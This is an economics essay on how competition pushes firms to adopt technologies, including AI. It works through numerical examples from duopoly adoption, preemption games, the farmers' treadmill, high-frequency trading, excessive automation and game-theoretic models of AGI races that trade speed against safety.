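For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on an American survey of nearly 750 executives, found gains in labour productivity that varied between sectors.

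AI can give a firm an advantage even if the firm's profits stay flat. A firm that uses AI to keep customers it would otherwise have lost will see no rise in profit, and neither will one that passes all its savings on in lower prices. In Marx's example, too, the manufacturers end up with the surplus they started with, although any of them would have lost money by keeping the old method.

Comparing adopters with competing non-adopters would help to settle this, and several studies from 2026 do so in part. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) finds that firms that install AI products go on to patent more than firms that don't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms that use AI more widely tend to perform better. But *Firm Data on AI* reports that younger and more productive firms use AI more, so here again the adopters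 may have been stronger before they adopted. A difference between the two groups also doesn't show whether one took business from the other.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a test much like the French one, which would check whether the firms least exposed to AI do worse when rivals in the same industry and province are more exposed. So far the paper has tried the method only on simulated firms. Field experiments come closer to showing cause and effect, but they usually measure the effects on one firm and not on its rivals. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that generative AI raised sales at an online retailer. The researchers say they cannot attribute all of the increase to a larger market, and that the effect may change as competing platforms adopt similar tools.

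### Which capabilities become advantages

Shelton's "every" is too strong. The capabilities most likely to put a firm ahead are those that ease whatever is holding it back, improve something customers compare, and depend on assets that rivals cannot quickly buy. Robots in a large exporting factory nearly meet all three conditions. Koch and colleagues found that robots raised productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) only in firms that also exported. In those firms, productivity was more than 1.3% higher a year after adoption. They think this is because exporters serve larger markets.

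A capability that gives a company no advantage today may give it one later, even if the capability itself doesn't improve. Writing code faster does little for a company whose reviewers are already overloaded, or whose customers have all the apps they want. But if automated review becomes good enough to trust, the same coding tool may suddenly be worth much more, and a firm that has spent a year learning to use it will be better placed than one that is just starting.

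Tools that anyone can buy rarely keep a firm ahead for long, but a firm may still fall behind without them. Of the ten travel sites, the last to keep its ordinary page gets only about 5% of the citations, and it can get back to 10% by rewriting the page as the others have. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* describes a similar "adoption bind" among the Bangladeshi freelancers. Each uses AI to avoid being replaced by it, but when rival freelancers and customers use it too, the work seems easier and the going rate falls. The paper offers this bind as a proposition to test, and none of the freelancers said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

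## How an advantage becomes pressure to deploy

How much a firm expects to lose by holding back a capability depends on what the capability costs and what rivals do. A market with two firms is enough to show how these factors interact.

Suppose both firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their combined output. A unit costs 40 to make by the old method, or 28 with a new machine. If one firm makes x units at a cost of c each and the other makes y, the first firm earns

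(100 − x − y − c) × x,

which is highest when x = (100 − y − c)/2. If both use the old method, each makes 20 units, because 20 is the best reply to 20. The price is then 60 and each firm earns 400. If only one has the machine, it makes 28 units and its rival makes 16. If both have it, they make 24 each. The table gives their profits before they pay for the machine, with firm A's profit first.

| | B keeps the old method | B buys the machine |
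|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old method | 400, 400 | 256, 784 |
| A buys the machine | 784, 256 | 576, 576 |

A firm gains 384 by buying the machine if its rival has not bought one, and 320 if the rival has. Whether either firm is under pressure to buy depends on what the machine costs.

| Cost of the machine | Who buys it | One firm's final profit | The other firm's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
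| 100 | Both | 476 | 476 |
| 300 | Both | 276 | 276 |
| 350 | Only one | 434 | 256 |
| 390 | Neither | 400 | 400 |

If the machine costs between 176 and 320, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 300, for example, both buy it and each earns 276 instead of 400. At 350, the second firm would gain only 320 by buying, so it accepts the lower profit. At 390, neither firm buys the machine, even though it would cut unit cost by 30%. Shelton's third step, from advantage to pressure, therefore holds for both firms only if the machine is cheap enough.

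The firms' customers benefit when both firms buy the machine. The price falls from 60 to 52, and customers buy 48 units instead of 40. Economists measure this benefit as the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they paid, which in this market is half the square of the quantity sold. It rises from 800 to 1,152, so customers gain 352, while the two firms together lose 248 at a machine cost of 300. If the firms could agree not to buy the machine, they would escape their dilemma, but their customers would miss out on the lower price.

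This sum includes only the effects on the firms and their customers. If the machine also caused more than 104 worth of pollution damage to other people, society as a whole would be worse off.

### When each adopter adds to the pressure

Suppose the machine costs 300 and firm A has just bought one. Firm B's profit drops from 400 to 256. Buying a machine would raise B's profit only to 276, a gain of 20, though B may well feel that it has no choice but to follow. Before A bought, B would have gained 84 by buying. The gain is smaller now because the machine saves 12 on every unit and B sells fewer units.

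A rival's adoption can therefore hurt a firm badly and still reduce what the firm would gain by adopting too. Economists call such decisions strategic substitutes. Rewriting pages for AI search tools is another example, because the last of the ten travel sites to do it gains less than the first.

Firms' decisions to adopt a technology are strategic complements if a rival's adoption raises a firm's own gain from adopting. This happens with network effects, where a technology is worth more to each user when others use it too. Suppose an electronic booking format saves a haulage firm $10 a month for every other firm that uses it, and costs $45 a month to run. The first firm to adopt it saves nothing and loses $45 a month. But once five firms use it, the sixth gains $5 a month by adopting it, and the seventh gains $15. Complements can therefore delay a technology as well as spread it, because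 every firm may wait for the others to start.

Rewards for rank can work either way. Suppose ten firms supply a supermarket, and a new tool makes any firm that uses it a better supplier than any firm that doesn't. The supermarket might pay the best supplier a bonus of 100 or charge the worst a penalty of 100. In either case, it breaks ties by drawing lots.

| Rivals already using the tool | Gain from adopting if the best supplier wins 100 | Gain from adopting if the worst supplier loses 100 |
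|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 11 |
| 5 | 17 | 20 |
| 8 | 11 | 50 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 |

If the tool costs 15, six firms adopt it to compete for the bonus, and the other four do better without it. With the penalty, no firm wants to adopt the tool first, but once four firms have adopted it, the rest will too.

A single large prize can also make a rival's adoption a reason to adopt, at least for the leading firm. A leader that is sure to win without the tool has no use for it until a challenger's purchase threatens its lead. For a challenger too far behind to catch up, the leader's purchase is a reason not to adopt. Tullock's contest has the same feature, since as a rival spends more, a firm's best response is to spend more at first and then less.

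Pressure therefore grows with each new adopter only where firms' adoption decisions are complements. Even then, the first firm to adopt needs another reason, such as a subsidy, unusually low costs or an optimistic manager. Where the decisions are substitutes, adoption may stop while some firms still use the old method.

### Racing to be first

So far the firms have had to buy now or never. Real firms can also wait, and new machines usually get cheaper. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, analysed two identical firms that weigh the profit they lose by waiting against the money they save. Hoppe (2002) notes in a survey of later research, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, that a market like the one above satisfies Reinganum's assumptions.

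Suppose the profits in the first table recur every year. The machine costs 4,000 today, its price falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%. Waiting then saves a firm money at a yearly rate of a fifth of the machine's current price. The first buyer gains 384 a year, so it should wait until a fifth of the price has fallen to 384, which happens after 7.3 years, when the machine costs 1,920. The second buyer gains only 320 a year, so it should wait 9.2 years, until the price is 1,600. The firms adopt at different times even though they are identical and know exactly what the machine is worth.

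A companion paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981), shows that many identical firms still adopt a technology one after another, provided that adoption is worth less when more firms have already adopted.

Reinganum's firms commit to their purchase dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asked what happens if firms can change their minds. The firm that buys first does better, so if one plans to buy after 7.3 years, the other will want to buy slightly earlier. The one that planned to buy at 7.3 years will then want to move earlier still. This continues until going first is no better than going second. In the example, the first purchase then happens about ten months from now, when the machine still costs 3,680.

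The table shows what each course is worth to the firms today, after the cost of the machines.

| | First purchase | Second purchase | First buyer's value | Second buyer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms commit to dates in advance | 7.3 years | 9.2 years | 4,090 | 3,949 |
| Firms race to be first | 0.8 years | 9.2 years | 3,315 | 3,315 |
| Firms wait and buy together | 15.1 years | 15.1 years | 4,194 | 4,194 |
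| Neither ever buys | – | – | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The race uses up the whole advantage of being first, and leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the machine. But Fudenberg and Tirole found that late adoption by both firms is also an equilibrium if the gain from getting in first is small enough. The example meets this condition, because a firm that adopts first can get at most 4,090, which is less than the 4,194 it gets if both wait. The two firms may therefore race or wait, depending on what each expects the other to do.

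Customers would prefer the race, because it brings lower prices sooner. If the firms race instead of waiting together, customers gain about 1,510 in today's money and the firms lose about 1,760. The firms lose more than customers gain because the first buyer pays so much for an early start. In the earlier case, with a machine cost of 300, customers gained more than the firms lost.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that with more than two firms, a race no longer has to leave every firm with the same profit. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that several firms may then invest at the same time, even though each is trying to invest before the others.

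There is some evidence of preemption in practice. Hoppe describes Genesove's study of American newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy a press than a paper that still had a rival. But Karshenas and Stoneman, who studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain, found little sign that a firm's decision depended on how many others had already adopted them. The firm's size and the prices it expected mattered more.

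Competing firms can also be very slow to adopt a technology that turns out to be profitable. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no big American producer adopted it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of the country's steelmaking capacity.

### When rivals wait

A firm may wait because it does not yet know what a capability will be worth. If it cannot recover its investment, investing now means giving up the chance to learn more first. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) examines how competition affects this value of waiting when two firms can do research for the same patent. In the model, the patent's value changes unpredictably, and research takes an uncertain time to succeed.

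Suppose research succeeds almost immediately, the interest rate is 4%, and the patent's value has no trend and a volatility of 20% a year. By Weeds's formula, a firm with no rival should wait until the patent is worth twice the cost of the research. At 40% volatility, it should wait until the patent is worth about 3.7 times the cost. With a rival, one of the two firms will invest as soon as the patent's value covers the cost, so competition eliminates the value of waiting.

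Competition can also lead firms to delay investing in research. A firm that invests first gains a head start but gives its rival a reason to invest sooner, so each may hold back for fear of starting a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody begins the final sprint. Both firms wait longer than a firm without a rival would, then invest at the same time. This outcome is more likely when the patent's value is volatile or research is slow to succeed.

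The firms could still race early under the same conditions. Weeds expects them to wait because both do better that way, but waiting requires each to trust the other not to move first.

A firm can also learn from a rival's experience. In a model by Hoppe, the first firm to adopt a technology reveals to the other whether it works. The firms race to adopt the technology if it will probably work, but otherwise each would rather let the other try it first. A small fall in the chance of success can make both firms better off by turning the race into a waiting game.

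Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, found in a model of research races that firms may also wait longer if they cannot see one another's progress. Secrecy may therefore not always make a race worse. A firm that cannot see its rival's progress may fear the worst, but it also cannot tell exactly when it needs to move.

Going first may be less valuable than managers think. Golder and Tellis, whose work Hoppe also reviews, studied 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Earlier studies had left out failed pioneers, which made going first look safer than it was. But later entrants may have done better partly because they could choose markets that a pioneer had already shown to be profitable.

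### The farmers' treadmill

The American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a well-known case of this pressure in *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958). As in Marx's example, farmers who adopt a better method early earn more until others catch up and the price falls. Those who never adopt it may have to give up farming. Cochrane called this a treadmill, because farmers must keep improving their methods without becoming better off.

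Suppose each wheat farmer grows 100 tonnes, sells them at $200 a tonne and has costs of $15,000, which leaves a profit of $5,000. A new seed raises the crop to 110 tonnes and costs an extra $1,000. The first farmer to use it earns $6,000, because one farm's extra crop is too small to affect the price. Suppose the price falls to $160 when everyone uses the seed, because people do not eat much more bread when it gets cheaper. Each farmer then earns $1,600, and one who kept the old seed would earn $1,000.

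The gain from adopting has fallen from $1,000 to $600, so these decisions are substitutes too. Every farmer still adopts, because the seed brings in more than it costs. The $3,400 that each farmer has lost goes to buyers, who get more wheat for less money.

The treadmill depends on how much the price falls. If farmers can export the extra wheat and the price drops only to $190, each earns $4,900, almost as much as before. If the government keeps the price at $200, each earns $6,000. In "The Treadmill Revisited" (1996), Levins and Cochrane argued that farmers would then bid against each other for land, so much of the gain would go to landowners as higher rents.

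The number of American farms fell from nearly seven million in the mid-1930s to about two million today while output grew, which is consistent with Cochrane's account. But better-paid work in the cities also drew people off the land, so the decline does not show how many farmers left because their neighbours had adopted better methods.

Imitators can also push the leading firm to innovate again. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, modelled a dominant firm whose methods gradually spread to smaller competitors. They found that faster copying can speed up innovation, but only up to a point, and its overall effect is ambiguous.

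### Races that last a few microseconds

Researchers have measured competitive pressure unusually closely on stock exchanges, where the capability is speed. When the price of a contract based on American shares changes in Chicago, offers to buy or sell related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. A fast trader can accept such an offer before whoever made it withdraws it. Everyone can see the same news, so the outcome depends on who acts fastest.

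Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the exchanges' rules. An exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so even if several traders react at the same instant with the same equipment, one of them comes first and takes the profit. Budish and his colleagues found that competition had raised the speed a trader needed to win these trading opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

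Standard market data record successful orders but not failed ones, which made it hard to tell how much money was at stake. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for nine weeks in 2015. These include the orders that arrived too late, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

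They found about 537 races a day in the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the first loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

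The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of them. Across a hundred shares, though, the races were worth more than £100,000 a day in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, extrapolating from a few weeks of trading in London. The study does not total what traders have spent to win races, which includes payments for microwave links, undersea cables and sites next to exchanges.

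Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. A prize for first place could produce this pattern, as it did among the supermarket's suppliers, where adoption stopped once there were too many firms to share the bonus. The six firms must be under strong pressure to keep up, since a firm whose equipment is 10 microseconds too slow may lose races it used to win.

Customers gain far less from races to trade faster than they do from cheaper wheat. Electronic trading as a whole has made it cheaper to buy and sell shares, but saving the last few microseconds adds little to that. Traders who make offers know that a faster firm may accept an outdated price before they can change it, so they charge everyone slightly more. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

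Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. This remedy would not require any firm to hold back. Being 10 microseconds faster would help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of that period, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, traders who wanted the same out-of-date offer would have to outbid each other for it. The 17% saving is a calculated effect of this change, which the London exchange did not try during the study.

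### Firms that automate too much

In the market with two firms, the machine lowered prices without making customers poorer. But workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms may replace so many workers with AI that they reduce demand for their own products. In the paper's model, firms do this even though they all foresee the result.

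By their numbers, AI does a $100-a-day job for $30, which saves the firm $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, leaving a loss of $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share those sales equally, the firm that automates the job loses only $5.

Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. Each of the seven firms then automates 65% of its jobs, because the last one costs $65 to convert and brings in $70, minus the firm's $5 share of the $35 loss that all seven bear together. If the firms acted as one, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. Compared with no automation, they would then gain about $6.10 a day in profit for each original job. By automating 65% of jobs,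 they gain only about $1.60. With a very large number of firms, each automates 70% of its jobs and gains nothing.

In this model, a rival's automation cuts a firm's sales but changes neither the $70 the firm can save on a job nor the $5 it loses. The firm's best choice is therefore the same whatever its rivals do, so the decisions are neither complements nor substitutes. A promise to hold back would not work, as with the two tribes in the forest.

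Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation could correct this. In the example, a tax of $30 a job would make each firm bear the whole loss and bring automation back to 35%. A tax on profits would not change how many jobs a firm automates, because it takes the same share of profit however the firm earns it. A universal basic income would not change this number either, although it would help people who lose their jobs. Retraining could reduce the problem. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, their extra spending would benefit every firm, and competing firms would automate too little.

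The result depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. Few people spend half their pay on shoes. If shoe workers spend 2% of their pay on shoes, each displaced worker costs the industry only $1.40 in sales, and seven shoe firms automate 69.8% of jobs when 68.6% would be best for them. The trap is serious only if the "industry" stands for a large part of the economy.

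Unlike in the market with two firms, cheaper production cannot lead firms in the basic model to sell more at a lower price, because the model also fixes each firm's output. The researchers relax this assumption in an extension and find that more productive AI makes the problem worse. They have not tested the model against data. They mention that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and that its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. That may show that a firm is automating, but not that it is automating more than would be good for firms as a group.

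Even clear evidence of excessive automation would not prove that competition caused it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a study by Beraja and Zorzi in which automation is excessive because displaced workers cannot borrow while they look for new jobs. Automation would be excessive for that reason even if there were only one firm.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) applies a similar argument to working hours. Dasdan argues that when workers become more productive, a firm always does better by producing more than by shortening the working day, even though everyone would be better off if all firms shortened it. The paper is a preliminary draft, and history only partly supports its argument. The paper cites research showing that annual working hours in industrial countries fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, with most of the fall before the 1970s. Firms were competing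 throughout, so competition alone cannot explain why the decline stopped.

Some firms may also be wrong to think that replacing people with AI gives them an advantage. De Neve (2026), in *The firms racing to replace people with AI will be the first to fall*, argues that firms that rush to do this risk damaging their own future. If he is right, a firm that keeps its staff should eventually do better than rivals that cut theirs, but it may first have to get through several years in which those rivals have lower costs.

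## Whether a danger shared by all slows the competitors

The seven firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* automate too many jobs because each bears only a seventh of the lost sales. A catastrophe that would ruin every competitor, including the firm that caused it, ought to be a stronger reason for restraint. Economists have recently built several models to find out whether it is, most of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some models imply that the size of the danger doesn't affect the race, and others that a large enough danger can stop it. A few assumptions explain most of the disagreement.

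"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Teams compete to build a powerful AI and may skimp on safety precautions to finish first. The model relates the chance of a disaster to the teams' abilities, their hostility to one another and what they know. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, calls the model foundational but adds that it doesn't explain why the teams invest in the race at all.

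### Spending on speed or on safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of those resources on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

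A toy version with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Each firm has the same budget, and its chance of building AGI first equals its share of the firms' total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share of its own budget that the winner spent on speed. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe is a loss of 50 for every firm. The table gives the equilibrium for different numbers of firms.

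| Number of firms | Share of budget spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 31% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 33% | 0 |
| 5 | 35% | −4.3 |
| 10 | 37.5% | −12.5 |

With five firms in the race, each expects to lose 4.3. But a firm that left would expect to lose 16.7, because the other four would carry on and it would share in any catastrophe without a chance at the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. She says a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

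The critical number also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety, but when there are more, it makes AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

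A firm may even gain by limiting its own speed. According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In the toy version with two firms, if one commits to spending only 15% of its budget on speed, the other's best response is to cut its own share from 25% to about 21%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 25% to about 19%, and the expected payoff of the firm that made the commitment rises from 25 to 26.

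But its rival expects 37, so each firm would rather the other made the commitment. The commitment also has to be binding, because once the rival has come down to 21%, the first firm would do better to go back up to about 24%.

### Why the size of the danger may not matter

In the toy version, firms take some care because a catastrophe would hurt them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even this restraint disappears at the moment of deployment. In the paper's model, two players can each deploy an AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything if the AGI is safe, but both suffer the same loss, D, if it isn't. Waiting while the other deploys doesn't protect a player from D, so D drops out when the player compares going first with going second. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

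In this invented example, the prize is worth 10, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether one or both players deploy. If both deploy, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize. The table gives player A's expected payoff.

| | For any D | D = 30 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A deploys, B waits | 8 − 0.2D | 2 | −12 |
| A waits, B deploys | −0.2D | −6 | −20 |
| Both deploy | 4 − 0.2D | −2 | −16 |

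If B is going to deploy anyway, A is 4 better off deploying too, whether D is 30, 100 or a million. This part of Tan's argument is correct, given the assumptions.

If B is going to wait, though, A's best choice depends on whether D is above or below 40. With D at 30, A gains 2 by deploying alone, so deploying is best whatever B does, and the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. With D at 100, A would lose 12 by deploying alone, so if both are waiting, neither has a reason to deploy.

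A larger danger also reduces how confident A must be that B will wait before A should wait too. With D at 50, A should wait only if it thinks B is more than 67% likely to wait. The threshold falls to 25% with D at 100 and to 11% with D at 200. The size of the danger therefore has a considerable effect on a player who is unsure what its rival will do, but none on a player who is certain that its rival will deploy.

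Even against a rival who is certain to deploy, the danger cancels out only if the second deployment adds none of its own. Suppose two deployments raise the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%. With D at 100, joining in yields 0.75 × 5 − 25, or −21.25, against −20 for waiting. At these probabilities, waiting is better for any D above 75, so the argument fails. Such an increase is plausible because two systems built by different companies might well go wrong in different ways. Abraham and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that a second deployment adds no danger, and they list it among their model's limitations.

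Tan also includes the cost of deployment. Suppose this cost is 2, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing. By Tan's formulas, a player would rather be first than second if the AGI is worth more than 2.5, whatever D is. But the player can expect to gain from deploying only if the AGI is worth more than 10 when D is 30, or 27.5 when D is 100. If the AGI's value is between 2.5 and that higher threshold, players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as D grows.

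The danger can even speed players up if each thinks it is more careful than the other, though at least one of them must be wrong. If A believes that its own AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 20% chance, building AGI before B does is worth an extra 0.05D to A, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It is 1.5 when D is 30 and 5 when D is 100, so the players who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

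In Tan's account, a nuclear standoff is different because a country that waits survives as long as its enemy waits too. The harm a nuclear war would do is therefore a reason against striking, not against waiting, so a more destructive war deters more. But the players in the table above are also safe as long as both wait. The contrast depends on assuming that a rival is certain to deploy but not certain to strike.

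One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys, so that it does not cancel out when a player compares deploying with waiting. For a player to wait as long as is best for the two players combined, the liability has to equal 2D, which covers the loss D to each of them. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but says that smaller sums would still help.

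The other remedy is to share the prize, which reduces the loss from coming second. For this to work with a deployment cost of 2 and a 20% risk, the loser would have to receive 43% of the prize when D is 30 and 48% when D is 100. If the players split the prize equally, neither has any reason to hurry.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would not slow the race, because it would change only the players' estimate of D. But the table suggests that an accident that raised their estimate from 30 to 100 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both can safely wait. The accident would have no effect only if each player already no longer expected the other to wait.

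### Whether it is a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues model two countries, such as the United States and China, that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme to develop AGI. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it has a 70% chance and the other has 30%. Accelerating alone therefore adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, which is worth 16 (20% of the 80-point difference between first and second). If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

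If c is less than 16, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 16, neither gains by accelerating alone, so both holding back is stable. Both accelerating is also stable, because a country whose rival has already accelerated raises its own chance from 30% to 50% by following. That increase is again worth 16, and the country bears c whether or not it follows.

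Tan's cancellation effect is therefore also present in the RAND model. The two models differ on whether both players can still hold back. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his own players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given. But a race can run for years before anyone is ready to deploy, and Tan sets his threshold by comparing going first with going second, leaving out the possibility that neither goes. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model of adoption, both firms can wait if the gain from going first is small enough, and in Tan's suicide region the player who goes first expects a loss.

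One argument holds that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma because racing is so dangerous. If racing while its rival holds back is likely enough to end in disaster, an actor gains nothing by it, and needs reassurance that the rival will hold back more than it needs enforcement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) similarly proposes that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

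In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dasdan notes that an actor who expects to win may prefer the race, which is another, less comforting reason to doubt that this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example with a prize of 10 and D at 30, suppose A thinks it would win nine times out of ten if both deployed. It then expects to gain 0.8 × 9 − 6, or 1.2, from a race and nothing from restraint. If B is equally confident, neither would sign even a perfectly enforceable agreement, although together they can expect to lose 4 by racing.

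Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would strike the winner too, and that nobody can be sure of winning. Both points are true, but how much they matter depends on D. With D at 100, even a player certain to win expects to lose 12 from a race, so overconfidence no longer prevents an agreement. With D at 30, a player will prefer to race if it thinks its chance of winning is better than 75%.

Actors who do need to build trust might find it somewhat easier if they interact repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. If the gain from accelerating alone is still 16 and c is 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. With these values and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as the cautious programme earns at least 0.67 more a round than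 accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more.

Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems far off. But this holds only if caution is more beneficial than speed in the meantime, which may not be true for a business whose customers want the latest model. Each country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerated. This threat can also support restraint, provided that both countries benefit enough from caution and can tell when the other has abandoned it.

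### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Players in the single-round models choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. They ask when such firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to. Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match.

Safety research raises a threshold at a steady speed g, which is slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once one is, a disaster may happen at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at a rate of

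exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability is measured in years of full-speed work, α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. At full speed, a firm's own progress then raises its profit by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. Suppose also that the safety threshold rises at half of full speed and that the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year until disaster strikes, whereas if both pace, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster.

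A profit stream that grows at 5% and is discounted at 30% is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or four times the current year's profit. When the firms race, the yearly risk of disaster has the same effect as raising the discount rate. The table compares the two for firms that start tied at the threshold and face a constant risk above it.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
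|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.4 | 4.0 | Only racing |
| 7.5% | 3.6 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 2.9 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

The boundaries between these regions are at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 5% and 10% in this example. Below 5%, the extra growth from racing outweighs the added risk. No promise to pace can last, because either firm can get at least the value of a joint race by racing alone.

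Between 5% and 10%, both firms prefer pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other loses profit by slowing down and gains no safety, because the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead. This is Tan's cancellation effect again, and it explains why racing can continue even though both firms would be better off without it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

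Above 10%, a firm in the lead will slow down even if its rival never does. It gives up half of the 20% a year that its own progress would add to its profit, but avoids all the danger until the rival catches up. Racing in all circumstances is then no longer an equilibrium. But a leader that starts too far above the threshold may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

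Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms gain less by outrunning safety research that moves almost as fast as they do. If the threshold rises at 80% of full speed, the boundaries fall to 2% and 4%. A yearly risk of 4.5%, which previously allowed only racing, then allows only pacing. Patience also favours pacing if the danger grows as the firms move further above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous stages.

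In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm holds a new capability internally for a fixed time before deploying it. The capability brings in profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. A firm can use this delay to race in secret while its rival paces, and by the time the rival notices and speeds up, the firm has a permanent lead.

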